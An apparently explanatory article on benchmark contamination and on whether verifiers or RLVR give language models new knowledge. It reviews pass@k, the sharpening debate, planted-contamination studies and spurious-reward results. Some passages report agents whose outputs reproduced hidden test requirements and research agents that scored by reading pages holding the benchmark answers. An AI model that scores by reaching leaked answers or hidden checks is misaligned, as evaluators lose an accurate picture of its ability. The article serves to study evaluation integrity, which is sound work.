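# Training-data contamination and claims that a verifier gave a language model new knowledge

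## What it means to say a verifier added knowledge

A large language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and can then generate text. Developers measure these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. Sometimes the training text already contains the questions or their answers, which researchers call training-data contamination. A contaminated model can score well by recalling what it saw in training, and researchers cannot tell from the score alone whether it did.

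When a second program checks a model's answers, contamination can make it hard to tell whether the checking gave the model new knowledge. Developers have raised scores in mathematics and programming by sampling many answers and keeping those that pass a check, or by training the model to produce more answers that pass. Whether the check added knowledge depends on what "adding knowledge" means and on what the model's earlier training data contained.

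### Generators, verifiers and guidance

The generator is the language model that produces candidate answers. A verifier is anything that scores them, such as an answer key, unit tests for a program, a checker for formal proofs, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict how good an answer is. Verifiers differ in what they contain. An answer key contains the answer, while a proof checker contains only rules of inference, so it can accept a proof that nobody has written before. A reward model contains whatever it learned in its own training.

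Verifier guidance means using those scores to select or steer the generator's outputs, or to train the generator. In the simplest form, best-of-N, the system samples N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Guided decoding scores partial answers and extends only those that score well, so it needs a verifier that can judge single steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes such step-level scores from outcome-level scores, which are available only once the answer is complete.

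Unlike both of these methods, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes the generator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLVR as the newest type of post-training, the training that follows the first long pass over text. In RLVR, the generator answers training questions, an automatic check gives each answer a reward, usually 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes rewarded answers more likely.

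A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one of eight answers is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the questions that most need a new idea therefore give the algorithm no reward signal.

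### Single answers and many tries

Single-answer accuracy, or pass@1, is the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a question that the generator gets right with probability p on each try,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the benchmark score is the average over questions. In practice evaluators draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

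The two measures can move in opposite directions. Take a made-up benchmark with two problems:

| | Problem A, per try | Problem B, per try | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 98% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Someone who looks only at pass@1 sees a much better model. Someone who looks at pass@64 sees a model that has lost a problem.

Pass@k also sets an upper limit on best-of-N accuracy. With a verifier that always recognizes a correct answer, best-of-N accuracy equals pass@N. A weaker verifier does worse because it sometimes picks a wrong answer when one of the N samples was correct.

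### Three readings of the claim

"The verifier supplied new knowledge" can mean at least three things, which go here by the names transfer, derivation and recall.

Transfer means that information passes from the verifier into the output. Suppose a generator has no information about the subject of a four-option multiple-choice question. Sampling until all four options have appeared, then using an answer key to select one, gives a score of 100%, and all of the knowledge came from the key. Selecting one of N candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits, which is 8 bits for N = 256. If the answer is a six-digit number, 256 blind guesses will include it about 0.03% of the time. So if best-of-256 often succeeds on such questions, the generator must already have given the right number a higher probability than blind guessing would. Guided decoding has a looser limit because the verifier affects the choice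 at every step, and a verifier that had the answer and scored every token could convey all of it. RLVR can store verdicts on the training questions in the model's weights, but a test question outside the training set gets no verdict.

In derivation, the search produces an answer that neither program contained. For example, if the task is to find two factors of 8,051, the generator proposes pairs of numbers and the verifier multiplies each pair until 83 × 97 gives the right product. The verifier contained no factors, and the search can succeed even if 8,051 never appeared in the generator's training data.

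In recall, the answer is already in the generator's weights, but the generator seldom produces it. A generator that produces a memorised answer once in 100 tries will produce it at least once in 256 tries with probability 0.92. RLVR might raise the rate to 60 in 100, which would sharply increase the score without adding any new answers to the system.

When a model recalls an answer from contaminated training data, it looks from the outside as if the model derived it. One system may recall from a worked solution that 8051 is 83 × 97, and another may find the factors by trial, but both return the same pair and the verifier accepts both. Telling recall from derivation requires evidence about what was in the generator's training data. Contamination can also be mistaken for transfer from the verifier, but that mistake is easier to catch because one can inspect the verifier and count what it could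 have conveyed. For example, a verifier that only multiplies the proposed factors contains no answers to convey.

### Degrees of contamination, and the cutoff

Contamination is mildest when the training data contains a question without its answer. The generator may become familiar with the wording, but it must still get the answer elsewhere. When the data contains both the question and its answer, as on a forum page with a posted solution, the answer has clearly leaked. A semantic duplicate is a training example that poses or solves the same problem in different words. It can help the generator as much as an exact copy, and a search for matching text will miss it.

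In the last case, the training data contains the fact in a text that was not written with a test in mind, such as a biography that gives a year of birth which is later the answer to a benchmark question. Many people would not call this contamination, since learning facts from text is much of the purpose of training. But for a knowledge-bound question, whose answer cannot be worked out without a particular fact, it has the same effect as a leaked answer.

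The training cutoff is the date after which no training data was collected. A question written after the cutoff cannot be in the data, although the fact needed to answer it can. A model that goes through RLVR after its initial training has a second body of data with its own cutoff.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, list contamination as one of three factors that inflate reported RLVR gains. The other two are unequal sampling budgets, which give the trained model more attempts than the baseline, and the trained model's tendency to answer where the baseline would have abstained. They found that several widely cited gains shrank or vanished under matched conditions. They still consider RLVR effective, and ask only that claims about reasoning stay provisional until such controls are in place.

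### Sharpening or expansion

Researchers have debated much of this as the question of whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) sharpens abilities the base model (the model before RLVR) already has or adds new ones.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They hold that RLVR makes a model find correct solutions in fewer tries, but that those solutions were already within the base model's range. In one experiment they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on competition mathematics. On 821 held-out problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. Training three times as long raised pass@1 to 28.3% and lowered pass@256 to 63.9%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, a similar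 trained model could solve 19, all of which were among the 23 its base model could solve.

With hundreds of tries, a model might reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the hardest problems solved in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 that the base model solved. They also found that distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise the whole pass@k curve.

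The case for expansion rests mainly on ProRL, a recipe for prolonged training that a team at NVIDIA published in May 2025. The team claims, in Tu and colleagues' summary, that long training reaches solutions that sampling from the base model does not, with the largest gains where the base model was weakest. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the clearest evidence comes from two-dimensional letter puzzles that the base model does poorly on. In the training that NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes, a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself, and the developers periodically replace that copy with a more recent snapshot so that the model can keep changing. Single-answer accuracy (pass@1) rose by 14.7% on mathematics and by 54.8% on logic puzzles, but both sides expect gains on that measure.

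Length could matter because RLVR samples from the current model, not the original one. A useful step that was rare at the start can become common, and the model can then produce longer solutions that depend on it.

"Beyond the base model" always means beyond it at some number of tries, k, and the two sides disagree partly over which k should count. Neither side claims that a correct solution is strictly impossible for the base model. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually contain one if k were astronomically large.

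### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Small studies still tend to find sharpening. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolates 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards; the base model solved every one of them within 64 tries. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19. That result led the developers to cancel a longer run, though they had not tried ProRL's recipe. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) also argues for sharpening. Pass@1 on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and coverage at 256 tries rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. The high initial coverage supports the paper's argument, but the rise in coverage does not obviously support it.

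*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) is the most careful test of the curves themselves. Neighbouring points on a pass@k curve reuse the same samples, so a visible crossing between two models may be noise. Under the usual limits on answer length, only one of the nine public RLVR models tested met Yang's standard for a real crossing, and it barely did. The length limits were also a problem, because an answer cut off before its result counts as wrong. At 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of one base model's answers were cut off, compared with 12.2% for a trained version.

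Yang then tested models on 1,060 competition problems, allowing 32,000 tokens. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model when given many tries. One was ProRL, which was 11.4 points ahead on a single try and 2.1 points behind with 128 tries. Two larger models showed no statistically supported loss. This is evidence against ProRL on competition mathematics, but it doesn't settle the question for the puzzles on which ProRL's strongest claim rests.

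Averages also hide changes on individual problems. Yang describes two AIME problems that the base model solved equally often, 14 times in 128. After ProRL training, the model solved one 105 times and the other never. On average, RLVR helped with hard problems, and the loss at large k came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which the trained model kept repeating the same wrong answer.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue for expansion from a similar observation. They followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 tries, and saw some become solvable during ordinary RLVR while a larger number of other problems stopped being solved. When they trained only on problems with no correct answer among eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks in that experiment. Their algorithm penalises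 wrong answers even when the whole group is wrong, so the verifier had contributed only rejections. Any count of "unsolvable" problems may include some that the model can occasionally solve, because a generator that succeeds once in 1,000 tries will show no success in 256 about 77% of the time.

Other work suggests the two camps have been studying different conditions. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. RLVR did not improve pass@128 within that range, but it did on longer problems when the RLVR training problems were just beyond the model's reach, at 11 to 14 operations. The skills carried over to a new type of story setting when that setting made up 1% of the pretraining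 data, but not when it made up 0.1% or was absent. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a comparable split in chess. Post-training amplified moves the model already preferred on easy puzzles, while on hard ones it could make correct moves more likely even when the model had almost never chosen them, though it also reinforced wrong moves.

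Teachers have so far done more than verifiers to expand what a model can solve. Across five models, Cai and colleagues found that plain RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. Adding a few worked solutions from a teacher before each round of RLVR raised it to 9.8 points above the base models. The new material came from the teacher's solutions, and RLVR trained the models to use it reliably.

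As of late 2026, the fairest summary is that ordinary RLVR mostly sharpens existing abilities, and that it can expand them under conditions researchers are beginning to identify. Settling that debate would still leave the question of contamination open, because pass@k does not separate derivation from recall. If a base model half remembers a posted solution and reproduces it once in 100 tries, the problem counts as within its reasoning ability under pass@256. Yang removed the overlap between the 1,060 problems and the data used to train one of the RLVR models, but the problems come from public contests and collections, and the base models' original training text may well include some of them. Much of the dispute rests on Qwen2.5 models, which have improved on some benchmarks even under random rewards. The arithmetic and chess experiments are less open to this doubt because their designers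 built the training data and kept the test problems out of it.

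## How a leaked answer becomes an apparent verifier gain

A leaked answer affects a verifier-guided score only through p, the chance that the generator gives the right answer on one try. The leak may raise p so little that the score barely changes on an ordinary test with one answer per question. But when the generator samples many answers and a verifier selects among them, even a small p can produce a high score.

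### From a rare answer to a reliable one

With a verifier that never makes a mistake, best-of-N succeeds as often as pass@N:

best-of-N success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here (1 − p)^N is the chance that N independent tries all fail. The table applies the formula to two made-up questions. The training data included the answer to one of them, which the generator partly memorized, but not the answer to the other.

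| | One try | Best of 100 | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-remembered answer | 3% | 95% | 99 |
| Unseen answer | 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

Both questions look unsolved on a single try. Now suppose a benchmark has 20 questions whose answers the generator has partly memorized and 80 whose answers it never saw in training. The generator scores 0.6% on single tries and about 20% with best-of-100. Someone who sees only those two scores could conclude that the verifier had given the system the knowledge to solve a fifth of the benchmark, even though about 96% of the correct answers came from the leaked questions.

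A generator that works out an answer from scratch 3% of the time also reaches 95%, so the rise alone is not evidence of recall either.

The same calculation applies to real memorised text. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave Pythia 12B, an open model, the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 50. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, reproduced 36 of them and then went wrong because the right token ranked second. Random sampling reproduced the whole continuation with probability 16.2%. They also drew 1,000 samples from a smaller Pythia model for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed success rates matched the formula. So a baseline that uses one greedy answer can make a memorised item look unknown, and any later gain from sampling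 then looks like new knowledge.

An imperfect verifier gains less than a perfect one from the same samples. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) drew four answers per problem from small open models and compared ways of choosing among them. A perfect verifier would have beaten a majority vote by 6 points on GSM8K, 12 on MATH-500 (competition problems) and 18 on JEEBench (Indian engineering entrance exams). A stronger model used as the verifier beat the vote by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points. When the small models checked their own answers under the same instructions, they did worse than the vote by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points.

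### How much a choice can convey

Choosing one of 100 samples conveys at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove the general limit of log₂ N bits for a choice among N samples.

The limit also holds for each answer separately. Best-of-N can return an answer only if it is among the samples, which happens with probability at most N × p, so selection can multiply an answer's probability by at most N. The unseen answer in the table goes from 0.01% to 1%, nearly the full factor of 100. The average shift is smaller than the limit. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines the usual formula for how far best-of-N moves the whole distribution of outputs, ln N − (N − 1)/N. For N = 100 this gives 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits. The formula is close to the true value when N is small compared with the number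 of possible outputs.

A few bits can still change a score substantially, as Mao and colleagues caution. In one of their experiments, 16 training runs with random rewards gained an average of 4.5 points on synthetic arithmetic, but the best run, which takes four bits to pick out from the 16, went from 13.5% to 80.0%.

A question of fact may also require only a few bits. Suppose the question asks for a person's year of birth, and the generator has no information about the person and guesses evenly among 100 plausible years. Each guess has p = 0.01, so best-of-100 with an answer key succeeds 63% of the time, and all of that knowledge comes from the key. Interpreting a best-of-N gain as either recall or derivation therefore requires an estimate of the score from blind guessing.

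### How RLVR makes the shift permanent

Take the verifier away from best-of-N, and the half-remembered answer is back at 3%. RLVR raises p itself, so the gain remains.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a mathematical analysis of GRPO, proves that under mild assumptions, repeated updates raise the probability of success above the starting model's. As a simplified example, suppose training multiplies the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), by 50. The half-remembered leaked answer then goes from 3% to 61%, while the unseen one goes from 0.01% to 0.5%, and an answer with probability zero stays at zero.

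GRPO also gets more signal from half-remembered answers than from unseen ones. A group of G samples changes the model only if it contains both right and wrong answers. *Knapsack RL* (2025) gives the probability of this as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that a single sample is right. With 16 samples per question, that is 39% for the half-remembered answer (p = 0.03) and 0.16% for the unseen one (p = 0.0001). *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) measures the same imbalance in bits: a pass or fail verdict carries one bit when p is 0.5, but only about 0.19 bits for the half-remembered answer and 0.0015 for the unseen one.

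Training does not multiply the success rate on every question by the same factor. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked a 360-million-parameter model through 50 passes over the GSM8K training questions, and GRPO pushed most questions towards being always solved or never solved. Yang found that where RLVR helped on problems the base model had solved only once in 128 to 256 tries, it typically raised the success rate two- to sevenfold.

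The amplification can also reach items that were not among the RLVR training questions. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) rewarded models for answering unrelated factual questions and found that the models then recalled more email addresses memorised in pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise reports that, on contaminated mathematics benchmarks, exact completion of memorised answers increased after RLVR.

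Earlier exposure to solutions may account for some of the sharpening seen in pass@k curves. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RLVR that followed fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same questions improved single-try accuracy but gave little or no gain over many tries, which is the usual sharpening pattern. RLVR applied directly to the pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper hypothesizes that the fine-tuned model had little left to discover because it had already seen the solutions.

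### Four routes for a leaked answer

The generator may have seen benchmark answers in pretraining, because developers collect pretraining text from the web, where benchmark questions and answers circulate freely. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four recent public base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. Some wrote out other questions from the same test set with their reference answers, none of which were in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K and 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of Python problems, and in one case copied a spelling mistake from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8% of GSM8K and 9.1% of HumanEval.

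When the researchers marked every reproduced item wrong, ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. This is deliberately harsh, since the model could surely have solved some of those problems without having seen them. But anyone who applies RLVR to such a base model and sees its GSM8K score rise may wrongly conclude that the rewards taught it to reason about arithmetic.

The training data of a reward model, or of a language model acting as judge, can overlap with the test, as *Skywork-Reward* (2024) found for public reward-model data. A verifier that has memorised an item's answer works as an answer key for that item. Its success there does not show that it can judge reasoning or that it will guide the generator equally well on new problems.

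Agrawal and colleagues faced a version of this problem. They built altered problems for their benchmark and kept only those that the strong checker had answered correctly, which gave that checker an advantage on them. They therefore reported results on the original problems separately, and the checker still gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points. However, the original problems come from public benchmarks, so the checker may have been trained on some of them.

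Test questions sometimes end up among the RLVR training questions, with their answers used to compute the reward. The generator never sees these answers, but it is rewarded when it produces one. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A generator that guessed blindly, with 16 samples on each of 50 passes through the data, would make 800 guesses per question and have a 55% chance of hitting the right number at least once. GRPO would then reinforce that answer. Real generators guess far better than that. It would be wrong to conclude that RLVR improved reasoning in general, because the weights have stored which answers were marked correct for those particular questions.

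This kind of leak is hard to detect from the trained model. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, mixed half of the AIME 2024 and 2025 questions into an RLVR training set, then tried to identify that half from the trained model. Standard detectors did little better than chance. They flag text to which the model assigns an unusually high probability, and RLVR doesn't train a model to reproduce a given text.

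The contents of a verifier can also reach the generator. Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses hidden tests to score agents on computer tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats an earlier audit and reports that the output of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro included hidden requirements on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. When the researchers prompted the newer model to list its instructions for a task on harmonising a melody, its output included all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, though the instructions mention none. Some such matches may be good guesses, since harmony textbooks give standard ranges. An observer who doesn't know about the leak would credit the agent with working out what the task required.

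An agent that searches the web during a test can find the benchmark itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tracked the pages that an open research agent read while answering questions from six medical benchmarks. The agent opened a page that gave the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, one of the older sets. After opening such a page, it answered correctly 97.5% of the time on MedMCQA and 73% of the time on the harder MedXpertQA. The researchers estimate that these pages inflated scores by up to 4%.

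Some of these comparisons are loose because they assume that questions with a leak and questions without one are equally hard. The leak is easy to confirm from the search record. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams. Without that record, a reader would naturally credit the gain to better research or multi-step reasoning. Even a generator with clean training data could show the same gain.

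### Five planted copies that seemed to fade

In the cases above, researchers had to infer what a leak did, but Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) planted one deliberately in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*. They continued pretraining four base models (Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion) on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. They trained a clean and a contaminated version of each model. The contaminated version's data also included five copies of the test sets of GSM8K and MBPP (a set of short Python tasks), all within the first 2 billion tokens, so more than 23 billion tokens of other text followed.

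The contaminated models' scores jumped when the test items appeared in their training data, more sharply for code than for mathematics. The advantage then shrank to nearly zero by the end of pretraining, so auditors testing the models at that point would have found little reason for concern.

Then the researchers gave both twins the same post-training, using only the benchmarks' training questions, which did not include the test items. Some pairs went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, and others through GRPO. The contaminated twins pulled ahead again, by as much as 4 points and by more than 2 in every case except one (the smallest Qwen model after fine-tuning, on GSM8K). Fine-tuning usually restored more of the advantage than GRPO did.

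The odds calculation suggests how an advantage can seem to disappear and then return. Suppose the clean twin answers a question correctly 1% of the time and the contaminated twin 3%. A test with one answer per question will hardly separate them. If post-training multiplies both odds by 50, the rates become 34% and 61%. These numbers are invented, and fine-tuning does not work by multiplying odds, but a difference in p can be too small to show in a benchmark score until later training increases it.

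Earlier papers found that models forget contamination, but given Kocyigit and Yildirim's result, the disappearance of a benchmark gain does not show that the answers are gone. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) planted benchmark questions in pretraining data and found that, with enough fresh text afterwards, even 12 repetitions could stop having a significant effect on accuracy. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicated the forgetting, although the effect of 144 repetitions remained statistically significant.

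### Why GRPO also helped on GSMPlus

Kocyigit and Yildirim asked whether the contaminated models had only memorised answers or become better at mathematics. They tested the contaminated models and their clean twins on GSMPlus, a benchmark made by editing GSM8K questions. After fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an extra advantage only on the leaked benchmark. After GRPO, they were also ahead on GSMPlus, by a smaller margin. The pattern was the same in code, where HumanEval was the benchmark that had not leaked.

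The difference between fine-tuning and GRPO grew with model size. Kocyigit and Yildirim subtracted the contaminated model's advantage on GSMPlus from its advantage on GSM8K, so a large value means that contamination helped mainly on the leaked items. In larger models, this value was higher after fine-tuning and lower after GRPO, where it sometimes fell below zero. They read this as a sign that larger models trained with GRPO learn broader skills from leaked material.

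The researchers suspect two causes. The planted items were good mathematical text, which could have helped as good training data normally does, and they were in exactly the format that the evaluation later used. A third possibility is that GSMPlus is too similar to the leaked questions. A model that has partly memorized the solution to a GSM8K question can reuse it on an edited version, and that may be enough when the edit leaves the answer unchanged. But HumanEval does not consist of edited MBPP tasks, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Familiarity with the format might explain both results, because the researchers presented HumanEval in the same format as MBPP.

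GRPO's reward in the mathematics runs depended partly on format. A correct answer earned 2 points, while the checks for layout and for a whole-number answer could together earn more. Both twins had the same rewards, so the format rewards alone cannot create a gap between them, but they could interact with what the contaminated twin had already learned. The study has no run that separates these explanations, such as one with the test items planted in a different format.

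The sizes of the gaps are uncertain. For a model with accuracy a on n questions, the study takes the standard error as √(a(1 − a)/n), then combines the errors of the two twins into a 95% interval. On GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, at 50% accuracy, the interval extends about 3.8 points either side of the measured gap. A single gap of 2 to 4 points is therefore about the size of the noise from the choice of questions.

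The formula treats the two scores as independent even though both twins answered the same questions, which probably makes the interval too wide. It also leaves out variation between training runs, although training the same model again with a different random seed could shift the gap. The better evidence is that a gap in the same direction appeared in nearly every model, on two benchmarks and after two kinds of post-training.

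### Up to 3,162 planted copies of MATH

Five copies in 25 billion tokens is a small dose. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on data containing different numbers of copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with full solutions. The number of copies was 0, 1, 3, 10 and so on up to 3,162, and the total amount of text was held constant for each model size.

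The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, and the largest model trained on roughly 6.9 billion tokens. One copy made up 0.02% of that model's training data, 100 copies 2%, and 3,162 copies about 64%. The smallest model trained on only 680 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about a fifth of its data.

With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores rose sharply towards the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

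The models' loss, which is higher when they assign the correct text a lower probability, fell much earlier. Researchers can fit a curve to the loss of clean models of increasing size to estimate a floor that such models would not get below with any amount of computing power. Almost every contaminated model in the study had a test-set loss below that floor, including most of those trained on a single copy. The floor is extrapolated from very small models, so its exact value deserves little weight. The finding still shows that a leak can make the correct text more probable well before the benchmark score rises, and under those conditions best-of-N can produce a sudden gain.

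Longer pretraining on fresh text diluted the contamination, in line with the earlier work on forgetting. Fine-tuning on MATH's training questions lowered the loss on the test questions for models with fewer than 10 copies and raised it for models with more. This appears opposite to Kocyigit and Yildirim's result, but their models were larger, were far less contaminated, and had finished ordinary pretraining before the leaked data was introduced. In the heavily contaminated small models, fine-tuning seems to have overwritten memorised solutions faster than it taught new skill.

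### Temperature and the length of the solution

At a sampling temperature of 0, a model always chooses the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it chooses less probable ones more often. In Schaeffer and colleagues' study, scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but it cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. The researchers suggest that high temperature could serve as a "truth serum" that removes the benefit of memorisation.

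That holds for single answers, but it may not hold with a verifier, because best-of-N needs some randomness to produce different candidates. Suppose a memorised solution succeeds every time at temperature 0 but only 2.5% of the time at temperature 1, a fortyfold drop. Best-of-100 would still find it 92% of the time. This assumes that every problem drops to the same 2.5%, and in practice some would fall much lower. But a team that uses a high temperature to guard against recall and then samples 100 answers may undo most of the protection.

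Length matters because one wrong token can stop the model from reproducing the rest of a memorised text. If the model gets each token right with probability 0.99, it completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. In the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens. At 400 tokens, the same change eliminated nearly all of the model's accuracy.

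The chance of an error also changes along the way, since the model has more of the memorised text to go on. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at token t usually follows

loss at token t ≈ E + A · t^(−α)

where E is a part that never goes away, A sets the size of the rest, and α sets how fast the rest shrinks. If E is well above zero, the chance of completing a solution falls exponentially with its length. If E is near zero and α is at most 1, the chance still falls towards zero, but more slowly. If E is near zero and α is above 1, the model grows certain so quickly that the chance levels off, and it can recite a solution of any length. More copies moved the models towards that last condition, while a higher temperature moved them away from it. A leaked answer that is only a year or a name has a few tokens in which to go wrong, so neither length nor temperature does much to suppress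 it.

### When the problems change

To test whether the contaminated models had learned any mathematics, Schaeffer and colleagues altered the test problems, though this method has its own difficulties. In one version they reworded each problem but kept its numbers, and in another they kept the wording but changed the numbers and therefore the answer. The gains disappeared in both versions. Even with up to 316 copies of the original problems in their training data, models of every size solved between 0.00% and 0.04% of the altered problems, the same as clean models.

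The failure on reworded problems is the more surprising of the two, because the memorised answer was still correct. These models had tied the solution to the exact wording of the question and could not recall it from a paraphrase.

The result is clear for these models, but it doesn't show how a larger one would behave. Even when trained on clean data, they solve almost no MATH problems, so they had little mathematical ability for the leaked solutions to improve. Kocyigit and Yildirim's models were up to about ten times larger and had finished ordinary pretraining. After GRPO, some of their benefit from leaked items carried over to edited questions. A model with some mathematical skill may adapt a remembered solution to new numbers, in which case its score on the altered problem comes partly from the leak and partly from reasoning.

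## The Qwen2.5 case: better scores from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that RLVR improved one of the Qwen2.5 family of models almost as much when the rewards had nothing to do with the answers as when they favoured correct ones. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that Alibaba's Qwen team had built for mathematics. The result was surprising because, although RLVR can make a half-remembered answer reliable, one would expect it to need a reward that favours that answer. Researchers have disagreed since about how much of the improvement comes from contamination.

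### A coin flip as the reward

Shao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on a public collection of competition problems, changing only the reward rule between runs. The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training, and its score was higher after 300 steps under every rule.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the answer key | 29.1 |
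| Majority vote | Matching the base model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Matching a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

A spurious reward carries either no information about correctness, like the coin flip, or wrong information, like the wrong labels. With the coin flip, the score eventually rose by 15 to 20 points whether a response earned a 1 with probability 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.001. With probability 0, all rewards were equal and the score did not change.

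Other model families responded differently. OLMo2-7B, whose developers publish its training data, improved only when rewards were based on correct answers. Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved with informative rewards, while spurious rewards left its scores roughly unchanged or lowered them.

The wrong labels may still have given the model a useful training signal. They were the model's own most common answers on problems where that answer was wrong. Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close to the truth, and a response can match one only if it contains a readable answer. Some labels of this kind may also be right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a study that built labels from a model's wrong answers and found that 16.4% of the labels were correct.

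A coin flip offers no such help. Gupta and Joshi describe a general result in which random verifier errors multiply the learning signal by

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A fair coin rewards right and wrong answers equally often, so J = 0. In two experiments, models trained at J = 0 learned nothing. Something other than information about the answers must have raised Qwen's score.

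### The habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues' main candidate explanation for the better scores was the model's habit of writing Python code to solve problems. Before RLVR, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained Python code, followed by output that the model wrote itself because it couldn't run the code. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it at most 35%. The share of responses containing code rose to around 90% with every reward, but later fell under correct rewards as the model's prose solutions improved.

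The team then changed the habit directly by making every response open with a sentence announcing a Python solution. This raised the score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. In another set of runs, the team gave no reward to responses containing Python. The format reward then stopped helping, as expected if code were the cause, but the wrong labels still raised the MATH-500 score by as much as before. Code therefore explains only part of the effect, and the team treats it as one example of a habit that training can amplify.

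### What the chat template hides

A chat template is fixed text placed around a question to mark where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Base models are trained on little or no text in this format. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using greedy decoding, scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with Qwen's official template and 72.2% without it.

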